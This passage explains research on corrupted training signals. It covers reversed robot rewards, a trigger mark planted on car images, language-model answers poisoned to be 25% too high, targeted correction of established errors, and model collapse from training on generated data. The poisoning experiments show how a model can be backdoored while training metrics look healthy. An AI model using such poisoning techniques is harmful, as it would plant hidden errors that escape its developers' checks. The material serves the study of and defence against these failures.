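| Robot | Half of the learning signals reversed | About 3,150 points | 494 to 1,493 points |
| Image classifier | A small mark on every training image of a car | About 90% of cars | 58% to 78% of cars |
| Image classifier | Car labels changed half the time, based on the classifier's current prediction | About 90% of cars | 23% to 50% of cars |
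| Language model | Answers to problems with percentages, ratios or fractions multiplied by 1.25 | 67% of these problems | 6% to 11% |
| Language model | The same wrong answers, kept or dropped according to the model's own answers | 67% of these problems | 13% |

Training looked healthy throughout. With the fixed error, the language model's loss fell from 0.24 to 0.007 because it had learned almost perfectly to give answers 25% too high. It still solved about 70% of the other problems, down from 77%. The robot's updates also continued with no sign of breakdown.

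In the first robot result, taking 1 point off every reward can change which policy looks best, even though the deduction is the same for every action. A run ends when the robot falls, so a robot that falls early avoids later deductions. The generous ratings in busy months can also change which policy looks best.

Zhang and colleagues injected all these errors deliberately, so the experiments show that training can look healthy while performance gets worse, but not how often this happens when nobody tampers with the data. Not every error did damage. When they changed half of the car labels at random, the classifier still recognised 92% to 94% of cars. It also stayed above 90% as its own predictions replaced the labels of the images it was least sure about, up to 70% of the training set. Reversing 30% of the robot's learning signals had no consistent effect. Reversing a share p of the signals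 multiplies their average by 1 − 2p, so the average keeps its correct sign at 30%, is zero at 50%, and has the wrong sign at 70%, where the robot lost up to 98% of its score.

These reversals are random whatever the robot does, so they don't form the kind of loop that produces reinforcement bias. The language model's answers did affect its later training data, but there is no sign that this made the error grow. Its accuracy was 13% after 1,700 steps, compared with 11% after 1,000 steps with the fixed error.

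### What targeted evidence can correct

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether outside evidence can correct an established error. A program searched for the best recipe among combinations of five ingredients, using earlier results to choose each experiment. In 19 of 20 runs, it preferred a broad region A to a narrow region B after 332 experiments, although B was better on average. The researchers then added accurate measurements to those 19 runs.

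| Added measurements | Runs corrected, random locations | Runs corrected, near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

Random exploration failed because a few random experiments are unlikely to land in a small region. When A was the better region, none of the added measurements changed the program's correct ranking.

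The image classifier gave a similar result. After training on marked cars, it changed its prediction for 34% of other images when the researchers added the mark to them. Further training on 50 selected images, about half of them marked images of things other than cars, reduced this to 10%, while training on the same images without the mark reduced it only to about 25%. Accuracy on cars rose from 48% to 81%.

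In both tests, the researchers already knew which belief was wrong and where to find evidence against it. Developers who don't know which of their model's beliefs are wrong would first have to find out, and neither test shows how.

### Training on generated data without a reward

Models can also deteriorate when they learn from unscored generated data, such as web pages written by earlier models. Researchers call this model collapse. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, a model produces the same word every time.

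The outcome depends on what happens to the old data. Suppose a learner estimates an average from a batch of real data, generates a new batch centered on that estimate, and estimates the average again from the new batch. The new batch's expected average equals the previous estimate, so the T-map returns every value unchanged and nothing corrects an earlier error. Each batch also adds random error with variance s².

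If each new batch replaces the old one, these errors add up to a variance of ns² after n rounds. If the learner keeps all batches, the newest makes up only 1/n of the data in round n and adds only s²/n². The total is then

s² (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65s². Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove the corresponding result for linear regression. The benefit doesn't come only from having more data. If the learner discards its old data but generates n times as much in round n, the variance still grows without limit, though slowly. After 100 rounds it is 5.2s², compared with 100s² for simple replacement and 1.6s² for keeping everything.

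Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same in small language models trained on children's stories. The models got worse from round to round when generated stories replaced the old data, but not when the researchers kept the old data and added the generated stories. Models that generated molecular structures also remained stable when data accumulated. Models that generated faces still got worse, but much more slowly than when the data was replaced.

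Keeping old data works here because it includes the original real data and the new errors are random. A model that trains on its own majority votes has no verified answers to keep, and its errors are repeatedly in the same direction.

Fresh real data also helps. If a share f of each new batch is real, the T-map's slope falls from 1 to 1 − f, and the variance in the example levels off at

s² / (1 − (1 − f)²)

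This is 5.3s² with 10% real data and 1.01s² with 90%. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports simulations with the same two shares, using diffusion models, which are common in image generation. The generated points spread further and further from the true distribution with 10% real data, but stayed close to it with 90%.
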